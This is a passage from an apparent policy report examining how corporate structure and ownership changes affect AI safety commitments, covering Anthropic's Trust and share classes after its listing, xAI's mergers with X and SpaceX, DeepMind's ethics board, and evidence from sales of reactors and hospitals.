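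This suggests that the failsafe is somewhere else. AI Lab Watch thought Anthropic might have been describing the trust agreement, the private document that governs the Trust. The September 2026 certificate supports this reading because, according to loops, it contains nothing that lets other stockholders override the Trust. It allows the Class T stock to become ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. The lawyers said in 2023 that the certificate and the trust agreement used a single set of amendment procedures, so the trust agreement may have the same stockholder thresholds without the board vote. Because this is a guess, a safety argument shouldn't cite 85% as the rule for ending the Trust.

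### What changed around the listing

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for the co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company also amended its certificate that month. One change replaced the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares with a single share. This sounds important but alters nothing, because the single share elects the same directors as the thousand did.

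The larger changes appeared in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October. After the listing, the company has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total while Class F exists | Yes |
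| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | The same as Class A |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

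Anthropic planned to issue the Class F share immediately before completing the offering. The certificate therefore had to change again after the version that loops read, as loops had predicted. We can't determine the current rules from the September text.

The Class F share votes as a majority of the co-founders choose. If they have no majority, it votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. New share issues cannot dilute it. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven co-founders at the company, so five of them would have to leave. With three left, two people could presumably decide how to cast the share's 50.1% of the votes.

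Investors also lost a board seat they used to fill. Before the listing, loops reports, common shareholders elected two of the seven directors, preferred shareholders elected one, and the Trust elected four. Anthropic had created the preferred shareholders' seat to represent investors. The Class F share now carries more votes than all other shares combined in elections for the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Outside investors can therefore elect a director only if the co-founders agree or fail to reach a majority.

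The Trust's most important power is to elect and remove most of the directors, and this power has no expiry date. The Trust has no vote on other matters that come before stockholders, so it can influence those matters only through the directors it elects.

### Who can amend or end the Trust now

The best available reading of the S-1, from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that the co-founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. This would explain why employees received a class of stock that carries votes on a few subjects and no claim on profits. Before the filing, observers thought investors held the power to override the Trust. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust.

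Anthropic has since filed a final prospectus, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) uses it to describe the offering. Three details that a safety argument needs are still unconfirmed: the exact vote required, whether Class E shares count towards it, and whether the directors must also agree. It is also unconfirmed whether the trust agreement is now public. It was not public in early October, when loops called on Anthropic to publish it and thought the listing might lead to its release.

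A register should therefore describe the override as a power that the co-founders and employees hold together, cite Mowshowitz for that description, and mark the threshold as unconfirmed. Its maintainer should then replace the entry with the wording of the certificate and the trust agreement, or leave the entry marked as unknown if the trust agreement stays private.

### How the votes would add up

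The new share classes can change the effect of a voting threshold even if the number stays the same. Suppose the override needs a percentage of all general votes and the co-founders cast their 50.1% for it.

| Votes needed | Points the co-founders lack | Share of the other 49.9 points they must win |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24.9 | About 50% |
| 85% | 34.9 | About 70% |

The co-founders would need somewhat less than this because they also own Class A shares. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or 1.68 billion in total. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. The co-founders therefore own about 10% of the company and cast at least 5 of the remaining 49.9 percentage points of the vote. At an 85% threshold, they would need about 30 of the other 45 points, or two-thirds. They would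 actually need even fewer, because Class N shares have no votes and the co-founders own a larger share of Class A than of the company.

On this assumption, outside investors can't override the Trust even if they all want to, because without the co-founders they have at most 49.9% of the votes. If the co-founders split and no majority forms, the Class F share copies the public vote, and the override would need 85% of Class A. It would also need 85% of Class A after the Class F share lapsed. The fifth co-founder's departure would therefore end the co-founders' ability to protect the Trust from investors, without any vote or amendment. That departure should be a trigger, and because the lapse takes 90 days, a developer would have time to prepare.

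Mowshowitz's reading can also be used to check the 85% figure. If the co-founders and employees can overrule the Trust without anyone else, then under an 85% rule the employees would have to supply the votes the co-founders lack, about 30% of the total. Either Class E carries a great many votes on this subject or the rule is something other than 85% of general votes.

### How a dispute over a release might go

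Suppose the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a release that the trustees consider reckless. The trustees would first have to hear about it. They could then ask the four directors they elect to stop it, and those directors have enough votes to do so on a board of seven. If they sided with management, the Trust could replace them and ask the new directors to stop the release.

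The co-founders could try to overrule the Trust, but they would need the employees' support. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff had no vote on the board's decision but reversed it by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they may also be able to overrule the Trust through a stockholder vote. A determined Trust could probably delay a release for some weeks, because it could likely replace directors faster than its opponents could organise a vote of thousands of stockholders. But it would probably lose a long fight against the co-founders and the staff together.

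### How the Trust has used its powers

The Trust was slow to use its right to elect directors. It was due to elect its first in September 2023, but AI Lab Watch notes that Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps until May 2024. By October 2026 the Trust had also chosen Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and, apparently, former White House official Chris Liddell. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the Trust, so loops inferred its role by eliminating the other possibilities.

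Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not filled the seat by 7 October. For more than four months, the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but had elected only three of its six directors. The September certificate gives the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, provided the chief executive is a director and has no conflict of interest. In the dispute over a release, the Trust's three directors could therefore have voted together and still lost on Dario Amodei's deciding vote. It is unconfirmed whether the Trust has since filled the seat or whether the tie-break survived the listing.

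This vacancy is the most useful item in the Trust's record because the documents entitled the Trust to elect a majority of directors even while the seat was empty. The S-1 words the same claim carefully, describing the Trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members". A register should count the directors in office as well as the seats.

The Trust has also been short of trustees. Of the original five, Jason Matheny left in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024, and by mid-2024 the Trust had replaced neither. Two more, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, left around January 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was appointed (Anthropic, 2026). By October Cuéllar was no longer a trustee, one seat was empty, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was the only original trustee left.

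These departures changed who holds the Trust's powers without changing the powers. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has since joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The four trustees in October 2026 were Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. Stubbs joined days before the S-1 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). None of the four made a career in AI safety, the first field of expertise that the S-1 lists for the trustees, though a physicist can learn to read a risk report.

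In October, the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Both owe their seats to the Trust, so the committee should be independent of the co-founders. It is unconfirmed whether the committee can halt a release, as OpenAI's can. According to the same report, the nominating committee is less independent. Because the Trust controls the majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The exemption is intended for companies with a dominant owner. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust, a supposedly independent body, holds that position.

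The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve certain reports. Anthropic's board can amend that policy after consulting the Trust, so these powers are easier to remove than its right to elect directors.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped in February 2026

The Trust had held the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board for 15 months when the company dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its rivals did. The Trust did not preserve that commitment, and what it advised is unknown.

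The trustees may have agreed with management, whose argument against pausing unilaterally could persuade someone who cares only about safety. They may have objected but found that being consulted gave them no way to insist. Or they may have had little time or information to form a view. Only the second and third possibilities would show that the Trust is weak. All three count against a safety argument that cited the old promise, because the Trust's existence did not make that promise permanent.

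Anthropic has kept to its new position. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow its development of advanced models only as part of an industry-wide effort.

How long a commitment lasts depends mostly on who can end it and whether any of them would refuse to. Anthropic's commitments and powers differ a good deal on both points.

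| Commitment or power | What ends it | Who could prevent that |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping risk acceptable whatever rivals do | A board vote after consulting the Trust, as in February 2026 | A majority of the directors |
| The Trust's role in approving some risk reports | The same | A majority of the directors |
| The Trust's right to elect most directors | An amendment with the Trust's consent, or the override | The trustees for the amendment, and probably the co-founders for the override |
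| The co-founders' 50.1% of general votes | The departure of five co-founders | The co-founders, by staying |

The Trust could make the first two more durable without any new legal power, by electing directors who would refuse to weaken them. It is not publicly known whether the Trust chooses directors on that basis. An author who wants to rely on a promise in the policy would do better to ask for it to be written into a contract, or into a part of the certificate that cannot be changed without the Trust's agreement.

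### Whether the structure protects the mission

Anthropic argues that the structure protects its mission from investors while leaving room to correct mistakes. The S-1 calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and KSL reports that the company wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Anthropic has also planned for the co-founders' departure. After the Class F share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against hostile takeovers. If someone who does not share the mission ends up with the Class T stock, the directors will still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. This protection is modest because those provisions only require directors to balance that purpose against other interests.

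The co-founders' control strengthens the protection from investors. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so with ordinary shares other shareholders would soon have outvoted the co-founders. Now the S-1 warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing control. This may help safety, because people with less money at stake have less reason to rush a release, though investors usually complain that such arrangements give power to people who don't bear the financial cost of their decisions. Having almost no vote did not keep buyers away. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports a strong first day,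 although Zinner notes that the shares lost more than half of that gain on the second.

Critics doubted the Trust long before the listing. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The author softened this after studying the certificate and tentatively called its voting thresholds "super reasonable". But that judgement was based on the distribution of votes in 2024, when no single group was certain to have a majority. That distribution has since changed, though the thresholds may not have.

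Unpublished documents could also matter. The September certificate implies that the Trust is party to a voting agreement among stockholders, and loops points out that the agreement could oblige the Trust to choose its directors in a particular way. There is no evidence that it does. Publishing the agreement would settle the question with little apparent downside, and Anthropic would have a strong reason to do so if the terms are harmless.

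Mowshowitz makes a different criticism, that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its membership supports this, since trustees with backgrounds in economics, health and national security are better placed to notice a conflict of interest or a badly run board than a test of a model's behaviour that was too easy. Overly easy tests are the sort of mistake most likely to make a confident safety argument wrong. The Trust can hire help or ask for outside reviews, so this is a weakness in how it has operated more than in its design.

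Founder control protects the mission from investors, but investors have not been the main source of pressure so far. Management proposed the February 2026 change, and there is no sign that investors forced it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also says in its S-1 that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve AI. Anyone who believes that will feel pressure to go faster, whatever shares they own. The Trust was supposed to be a check on people in that position, but they now hold most of the votes that are probably needed to overrule it.

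Voting rules also don't protect Anthropic from its suppliers' influence. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares around the time of the listing and has agreed to provide up to another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and has offered to help finance the payments for it, bought about $1 billion. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, but its computers and money still gave it influence.

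On balance, the listing protected the Trust better from outsiders but made it depend more on insiders. This is an improvement for someone who trusts the co-founders and worries about the stock market. But a safety argument should not assume that the co-founders can be trusted, because part of its purpose is to show that a model is safe even if the people in charge are mistaken.

| Premise | After the listing | Reason |
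|---|---|---|
| Outside investors cannot choose directors. | Strengthened | The co-founders' share outvotes them for every seat that the Trust does not fill. |
| Outside investors cannot end the Trust by themselves. | Strengthened | They have at most 49.9% of general votes while the Class F share exists. |
| Outsiders can see who holds which votes. | Strengthened | Anthropic had to describe its share classes in order to list. |
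| The people whom the Trust oversees cannot remove its powers. | Weakened | On Mowshowitz's reading, the co-founders and employees can overrule it together. |
| Anthropic will keep risk acceptable whatever its rivals do. | No longer true | The company dropped this commitment in February 2026, before the listing. |
| The trustees include a specialist in AI safety. | Weakened | None of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in the field. |
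| The Trust's directors outnumber the others in practice. | Unknown | One of their four seats was empty in October, and nobody has confirmed a replacement. |
| Ending the Trust takes a vote of a known size. | Unknown | The 75% and 85% figures come from an older certificate and applied to amending it. |
| No private agreement limits the Trust's choice of directors. | Unknown | The trust agreement and the voting agreement were not public in October. |
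| The board's safety and risk committee can stop a release. | Unknown | Its powers are unconfirmed. |

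## What happens to safety commitments when a developer is bought or merged

OpenAI and Anthropic changed their own structures. A sale or merger adds another difficulty, because the people who made a safety commitment may lose control to a new owner who never made it. Two cases show how much a reviewer can establish from outside: xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has changed its legal form and owner since 2024, and DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014.

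### Tracing a commitment through a deal

A reviewer should first identify the legal entity that made the commitment, which may not be the company whose brand is on the product. Whether the commitment binds the buyer depends on the form of the deal. The usual US rules, which have exceptions, are as follows.

| Form of deal | Contracts | Voluntary safety policies |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer purchases the developer's shares. | The developer remains bound. The buyer is not bound itself. | They stay in place until directors chosen by the buyer change them. |
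| The two companies merge into one. | The surviving company inherits them. | They last only if the surviving company keeps them. |
| The buyer purchases the models and equipment. | The buyer takes on only those it agrees to. | The seller may keep a policy and have no models left to apply it to. |
| The buyer hires the staff and licenses the models. | They stay with the developer. | They stay with a company that has lost the people who carried them out. |

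The last type is easy to miss because nobody buys the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a public benefit corporation that had signed safety commitments at the White House the year before. Inflection and its commitments remained in place, but most of the people who would have carried them out now worked for Microsoft.

Safety frameworks are mostly voluntary policies, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new legislation increasingly treats them as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. California's SB 53, for example, requires a large developer that changes its published framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A buyer can therefore drop a commitment lawfully, but doing so should leave a record that a reviewer can look for.

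Next, the reviewer needs to know who can approve or stop a release after the deal, and who can dismiss that person. The framework may not help, because it may still describe the company as it was before the sale. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 published frameworks. Those of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta carry the parent company's name, while Google DeepMind's carries the name of a unit inside Alphabet. A framework in a subsidiary's name can be good, but it contains no promise that the parent will leave the subsidiary's decisions alone.

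### xAI's change of legal form

Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required an outsider to assess each year whether xAI was having the positive impact it had committed to, and xAI to publish a report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts, from state records that CNBC had found, that xAI gave up this status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its mission.

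xAI had not yet published a safety argument when it made the change, so there was little to reopen. But the change removed a source of outside information and a legal reason for directors to weigh the public's interests. The public learned of it more than a year later, so a reviewer who relied on news reports instead of checking the state's company records would have kept a false premise in the register all that time.

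In the same month, xAI and other developers promised at a summit in Seoul to be open about their models' capabilities and risk assessments, according to Fortune (2025). xAI had given up a duty with some legal force and taken on a voluntary one. In July 2025, it released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report.

### The merger with X

xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates the merger to 28 March 2025. Because xAI was the buyer, its commitments stayed where they were. Musk was its chief executive and a director before the deal and remained both afterwards.

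Five weeks before the merger, xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework and promised an update within three months. The draft covered only models "not currently in development". xAI later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4 around September 2024, so the draft never applied to that model and could not be used to defend its release.

xAI (2025) published the update on 20 August, three months late. The draft had given only example limits for test results, and the update set two actual ones. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. But the update weakened several promises. In the draft, xAI said it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat and "would" shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably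 more likely. In the update, xAI said only that it "may" do these things.

The merger is probably not the reason, since lawyers often soften a draft before it becomes policy and the same person ran the company throughout. A clearer effect of the deal is that xAI began to cite X in its safety argument. The August framework describes public conversations with Grok on X as a way to spot risks and respond quickly. The argument therefore depends on a new governance premise, that the people responsible for Grok's safety will keep their access to what happens on X. That premise isn't strong. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that by early 2026 regulators were increasingly scrutinizing xAI because Grok had spread sexualized images.

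### The merger with SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and offered 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Acquires xAI as Elon Musk Aims to Build Space-Based AI Data Centers*. At those values, xAI's investors received about a fifth of the combined company, and SpaceX's existing investors, who had backed a rocket and satellite business, held the rest.

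In its June filing, SpaceX describes both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control", meaning Musk controlled the companies on each side. If a developer's only ownership trigger was a change of control, neither deal would have required it to reopen its safety arguments. Yet the second deal gave xAI a parent company with its own board and shareholders and a large business outside AI. A better trigger would also cover any change in the legal entity that owns the models or in the board that oversees that entity.

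SpaceX set out its planned governance in the same filing, ahead of its stock market listing. Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, elect five of the eight directors. Only a majority of those shares can remove Musk from the board or as chairman and chief executive, and Musk expected to hold enough of them to control shareholder votes. SpaceX planned one committee for audit and another for pay and nominations, but none for AI safety. Luke Nosek, who sat on DeepMind's board before Google bought it, is the only outside director whose biography mentions an AI laboratory.

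xAI's last framework before the SpaceX deal dates from 30 December 2025, and the first one found after it took effect on 30 June 2026.

| Subject | Before, in December 2025 | After, in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company named | xAI | xAI LLC, with no mention of SpaceX |
| Who approves a release | Not stated | Not stated |
| Condition for release | xAI weighs "various factors", including test results | xAI must judge the risks acceptable |
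| Numerical limits | Under 1 in 20 restricted answers; lying less than half the time on MASK | None |
| Checks on compliance | The employees assigned to each risk carry out periodic audits | Legal and compliance reviews; no mention of those audits |
| Concerns from staff | Anonymous reports, with protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation", with no mention of protection |
| Security | Enough to stop a motivated thief not backed by a state | A written goal that covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers |
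| Reassessment | Continual updates to the framework | A full risk assessment every year, and possible smaller ones after certain events |

The condition for release is stricter as written. In December, xAI (2025) allowed the release of a model that did badly on a particular test if the company expected the benefits to outweigh the risks. In June, xAI (2026) said it would not go ahead unless it found the risks acceptable. But outsiders cannot check whether xAI's managers were right to call a risk acceptable, whereas anyone with access to the model could have checked whether it met the earlier limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. Losing the honesty limit matters less, because a model that lied 49 times in 100 would have passed.

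The merger may not have caused these changes. xAI took much of the new framework's structure and vocabulary from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it might have made the same changes if it had stayed independent. Some of the missing protections may also still exist elsewhere. For example, SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, whatever their employer's framework says. A reviewer can conclude that the December limits no longer support a safety argument, but can't conclude that SpaceX removed them.

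One of the events that may lead xAI to reassess a model is having reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has materially changed". That is broad enough to cover a new owner or a new decision-maker, but the word "may" means that xAI doesn't have to reassess the model.

The company name on the framework's cover was out of date within days. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reported the new name on 7 July. In October, Musk said the name would change to SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026). A new brand does not by itself change who is responsible for the commitments, and xAI LLC may still be the responsible company. A register should record the legal name, and a rebranding should prompt a check of that name but not reopen the safety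 arguments.

Neither framework specifies who can approve or stop a release, so the biggest gap is the same before and after the deal. Musk probably held that power in both periods. If so, the merger changed the company more than it changed who decides on releases, and the premise that somebody at xAI could overrule him was already unsupported before the deal.

### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The Information reported at the time that DeepMind's founders had pressed for an ethics board to set rules for how Google could use their technology. In 2019, The Economist's magazine *1843* described a further contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would put any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built under that board's control. This was a stronger promise than most developers make today, because it would take control of such a system away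 from the owner.

There is very little evidence that the board operated. Google did not announce its members or publish any decisions, and journalists reconstructing its history describe a single meeting, which Musk hosted at SpaceX in 2015. The agreement has stayed private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it lapsed, whether Google and DeepMind replaced it, or whether it still applies to a technology they think they have not yet built.

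Meanwhile, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Instead, a council made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The long negotiation suggests that the founders doubted the 2014 agreement was enough to protect them.

A smaller case is better documented. In 2016, DeepMind appointed a panel of independent reviewers for its health business. The panel published annual reports, some of them critical, so the oversight did operate. In late 2018, Google announced that it was moving the team behind DeepMind's main health app into Google. This internal reorganization was enough to end the panel, even though no outside buyer was involved.

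A seller has the most bargaining power just before the sale. Afterwards, the former shareholders have their money and the founders work for the buyer, so nobody may be left with both the right and the motive to enforce a safety promise. A durable promise would be public, name an outside party that can enforce it, and give that party the information to know when to do so.

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, under DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. The new unit, Google DeepMind, builds Google's main commercial models. The merger put DeepMind's safety researchers closer to release decisions, but it made their managers responsible for releasing those models.

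Google's staff now make the release decisions. In April 2025 the company described two internal review bodies: a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by its chief operating officer, and an AGI Safety Council, led by another founder, Shane Legg. It is unconfirmed whether both still work the same way. Hassabis reports to Alphabet's chief executive, and no public document gives anyone outside the company a veto. A safety argument for a Gemini model can cite the internal review but should give the 2014 ethics board no weight.

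### Influence without formal control

An investor or supplier can affect a developer's release decisions without electing any directors, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. It usually does so by controlling funding the developer has not yet received and computers the developer uses but does not own.

Anthropic has both kinds of dependence. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion more to the company, of which $30 billion depended on milestones, according to Nolan (2026). If a milestone concerns the security of Anthropic's data centres, the condition might help safety. If it concerns revenue or launching a model by a certain date, delaying a release could cost Anthropic some of that money, and its managers would know this without Google having to tell them.

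In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity at Colossus, its Memphis data centre, to Anthropic, although its own Grok competes with Anthropic's Claude. Musk wrote that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The press release contained no such clause, and it is unclear whether the contract does (Fortune, 2026). Musk later described the lease as lasting 180 days, with 90 days' notice after that. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* points out that this is a much smaller commitment than a 36-month contract and lets SpaceX take the capacity back if it needs more for Grok.

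A power to cut off a dangerous developer could in principle be a safeguard, but here a competitor would decide what counts as harm and would gain computing capacity if it found any. A sudden loss of capacity could also make the developer's models less safe. Monitoring them takes computing power, so a developer that loses a data centre has to choose between serving customers and running its monitors.

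Anthropic says in its S-1 that its business partners' non-voting Class N shares generally become voting Class A stock when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A large sale by Google or Amazon would therefore give the buyers votes. The co-founders' 50.1% limits the effect of such a sale for as long as they keep it.

A reviewer can't measure this sort of influence from the size of a stake. The contracts are more informative, and these are the terms to ask for:

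| Contract term | What to check |
|---|---|
| Ending the contract | How much notice the supplier must give, and whether it can leave sooner on grounds that it judges itself |
| Conditional payments | Whether delaying or withdrawing a model reduces or postpones the money |
| Consent rights | Whether an investor or lender can block a new chief executive, a new supplier or a pause in development |
| Exclusivity | Whether the developer may move its models to another supplier, and how long that would take |
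| Information and access | Whether the partner sees models or test results before release, and whether it may deploy a model under its own rules |
| Rights to the models | Who holds the weights if the developer defaults, is sold or shuts down |
| Change of control | Which deals let the other side withdraw or demand repayment |

Listed companies usually remove the commercial details from the contracts they file. If a term stays secret, the developer could let an outside reviewer read it and publish a short statement of what the partner would gain or lose if the developer held back its next model for six months. Without that statement, the developer should label "we can afford to delay" as an assumption in its safety argument.

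### The case for a larger owner

A sale can also strengthen a safety argument by putting the developer on a sounder financial footing. Testing and monitoring are expensive, and a developer running out of money can't easily postpone a release. Before the merger, xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other companies. Bloomberg Government describes SpaceX as a business with lucrative government contracts and few credible competitors. xAI can probably better afford a three-month delay under SpaceX than it could on its own.

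The merger may have strengthened xAI's security commitments. The June framework bases xAI's protections on NIST 800-171, a US government standard for contractors that handle sensitive information, which the December framework did not mention. SpaceX must already meet that standard under its government contracts, so it had staff who knew how to apply it. But xAI also had its own reasons to adopt the standard, such as selling to the government, so the merger is a plausible but unproven cause. If the new protections work, they make a real difference, because a thief who steals a model's weights can ignore every rule about release.

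A larger company also has more to lose. The US government can suspend a contractor or end its contracts, so SpaceX could lose its launch business after a catastrophe involving Grok. Joining a larger company can bring a developer under stricter law, too. SB 53 imposes its fuller duties only on developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so a start-up could cross that threshold on the day a large company buys it.

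Google DeepMind is probably the best example on this side. It has the computers and security engineers of one of the world's richest companies, and it published the unusually explicit safety case that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, even though its ethics board had failed. An independent DeepMind might have had better formal oversight but less money to act on it, or it might have come to depend on a supplier of computers, as OpenAI did.

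These benefits are real only if the new owner puts money and attention into safety. SpaceX warned investors that integrating acquired businesses is "inherently complex, costly and time-consuming" and that personnel and organizational changes in its AI business were continuing, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Such reorganizations can leave a monitoring team without a manager or budget for months, however much money the parent company has. A developer that cites its new owner's resources should be able to say how many people work on safety now, how many did before the deal, and who can reassign them.

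SpaceX can pay for better security and more testers at xAI, but its money gives nobody there the power to refuse a release that Musk wants. The deal can therefore strengthen the security part of xAI's safety argument while leaving the part about stopping a release as weak as before, so a reviewer should record the two separately.

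## What nuclear plants, hospitals and banks show about changes of owner

Too few AI developers have been sold or merged, and their safety records are too short, for us to know whether a new owner tends to make models more dangerous. There is better evidence from other industries, because investors have bought many US nuclear reactors, hospitals and nursing homes, and researchers have compared those that changed hands with those that did not. If new owners made no difference there, a developer could reasonably leave sales off its list of events that reopen its safety arguments.

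### What happened to safety after a sale

Most of these studies use difference in differences. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed at sites with a new owner, then subtract the change at similar sites over the same years. If infections fell by 10% at hospitals that were sold and by 30% at similar hospitals that were not, the sales look harmful. The method can still mislead when buyers pick sites that were already improving or declining.

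As US states opened their electricity markets to competition around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with those that were not sold and found that safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. The measures included fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation, and unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction. The sold reactors also produced more electricity under their new owners, so the drop in incidents cannot be explained by reactors running less.

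In an earlier draft, Hausman (2011) had concluded only that safety "did not deteriorate, and in some cases increased", and that weaker claim has held up better. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) responded in a published comment. The sales probably did no large harm and may have helped. But serious incidents are rare enough that these studies could miss a small effect. The studies also can't measure the chance of a meltdown directly, so they have to assume that a plant with fewer fires and shutdowns is less likely to have one.

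The results from health care are less reassuring. Many buyers there are private equity firms, which raise money from investors to buy companies, often borrow much of the price, and usually aim to sell within several years. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared about 660,000 stays at 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 4.2 million stays at 259 similar hospitals. The patients were all on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. In the three years after a purchase, complications such as falls and infections rose by 25.4% relative to the other hospitals. Bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that staff place in large veins, rose by about 38%, although the hospitals placed fewer lines.

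*Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* cites the 25.4% increase in complications in its case against the pursuit of profit in medicine. That increase was about 4.6 complications per 10,000 stays, and Kannan and colleagues found no rise in deaths. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, perhaps because the purchased hospitals treated somewhat younger patients and transferred more of them elsewhere.

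Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, found that private equity ownership of nursing homes increased mortality among Medicare patients by 11%. A simple comparison would have hidden much of this increase because the purchased homes took in healthier patients. The researchers therefore used the distance between patients and nursing homes, which affects which home people choose but has little to do with how ill they are. The 11% applies to patients whose choice depended on distance, not to everyone in a nursing home. A draft of the paper, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the increase at 10% and estimated that it amounted to 20,150 deaths over twelve years.

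Other studies of private equity found no harm, or some benefit. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (2022) covered more than 21 million Medicare patients with one of five conditions. After purchases, the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell by 1.4 percentage points, with no significant difference for the other four conditions. This is compatible with the findings of Kannan and colleagues, since a hospital can get better at treating heart attacks while getting worse at preventing infections. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after firms bought primary care practices, and a modest fall in emergency visits.

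A new owner can also change whom an organisation serves. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) compared 66 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 290 others. At the purchased hospitals, the share of births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, fell by 12%. A study that looked only at complications per patient would miss this. Similarly, a new owner could move an AI developer from office software into military or medical work. The developer's incident rate might stay the same for a while, but its old tests would be based on its previous users.

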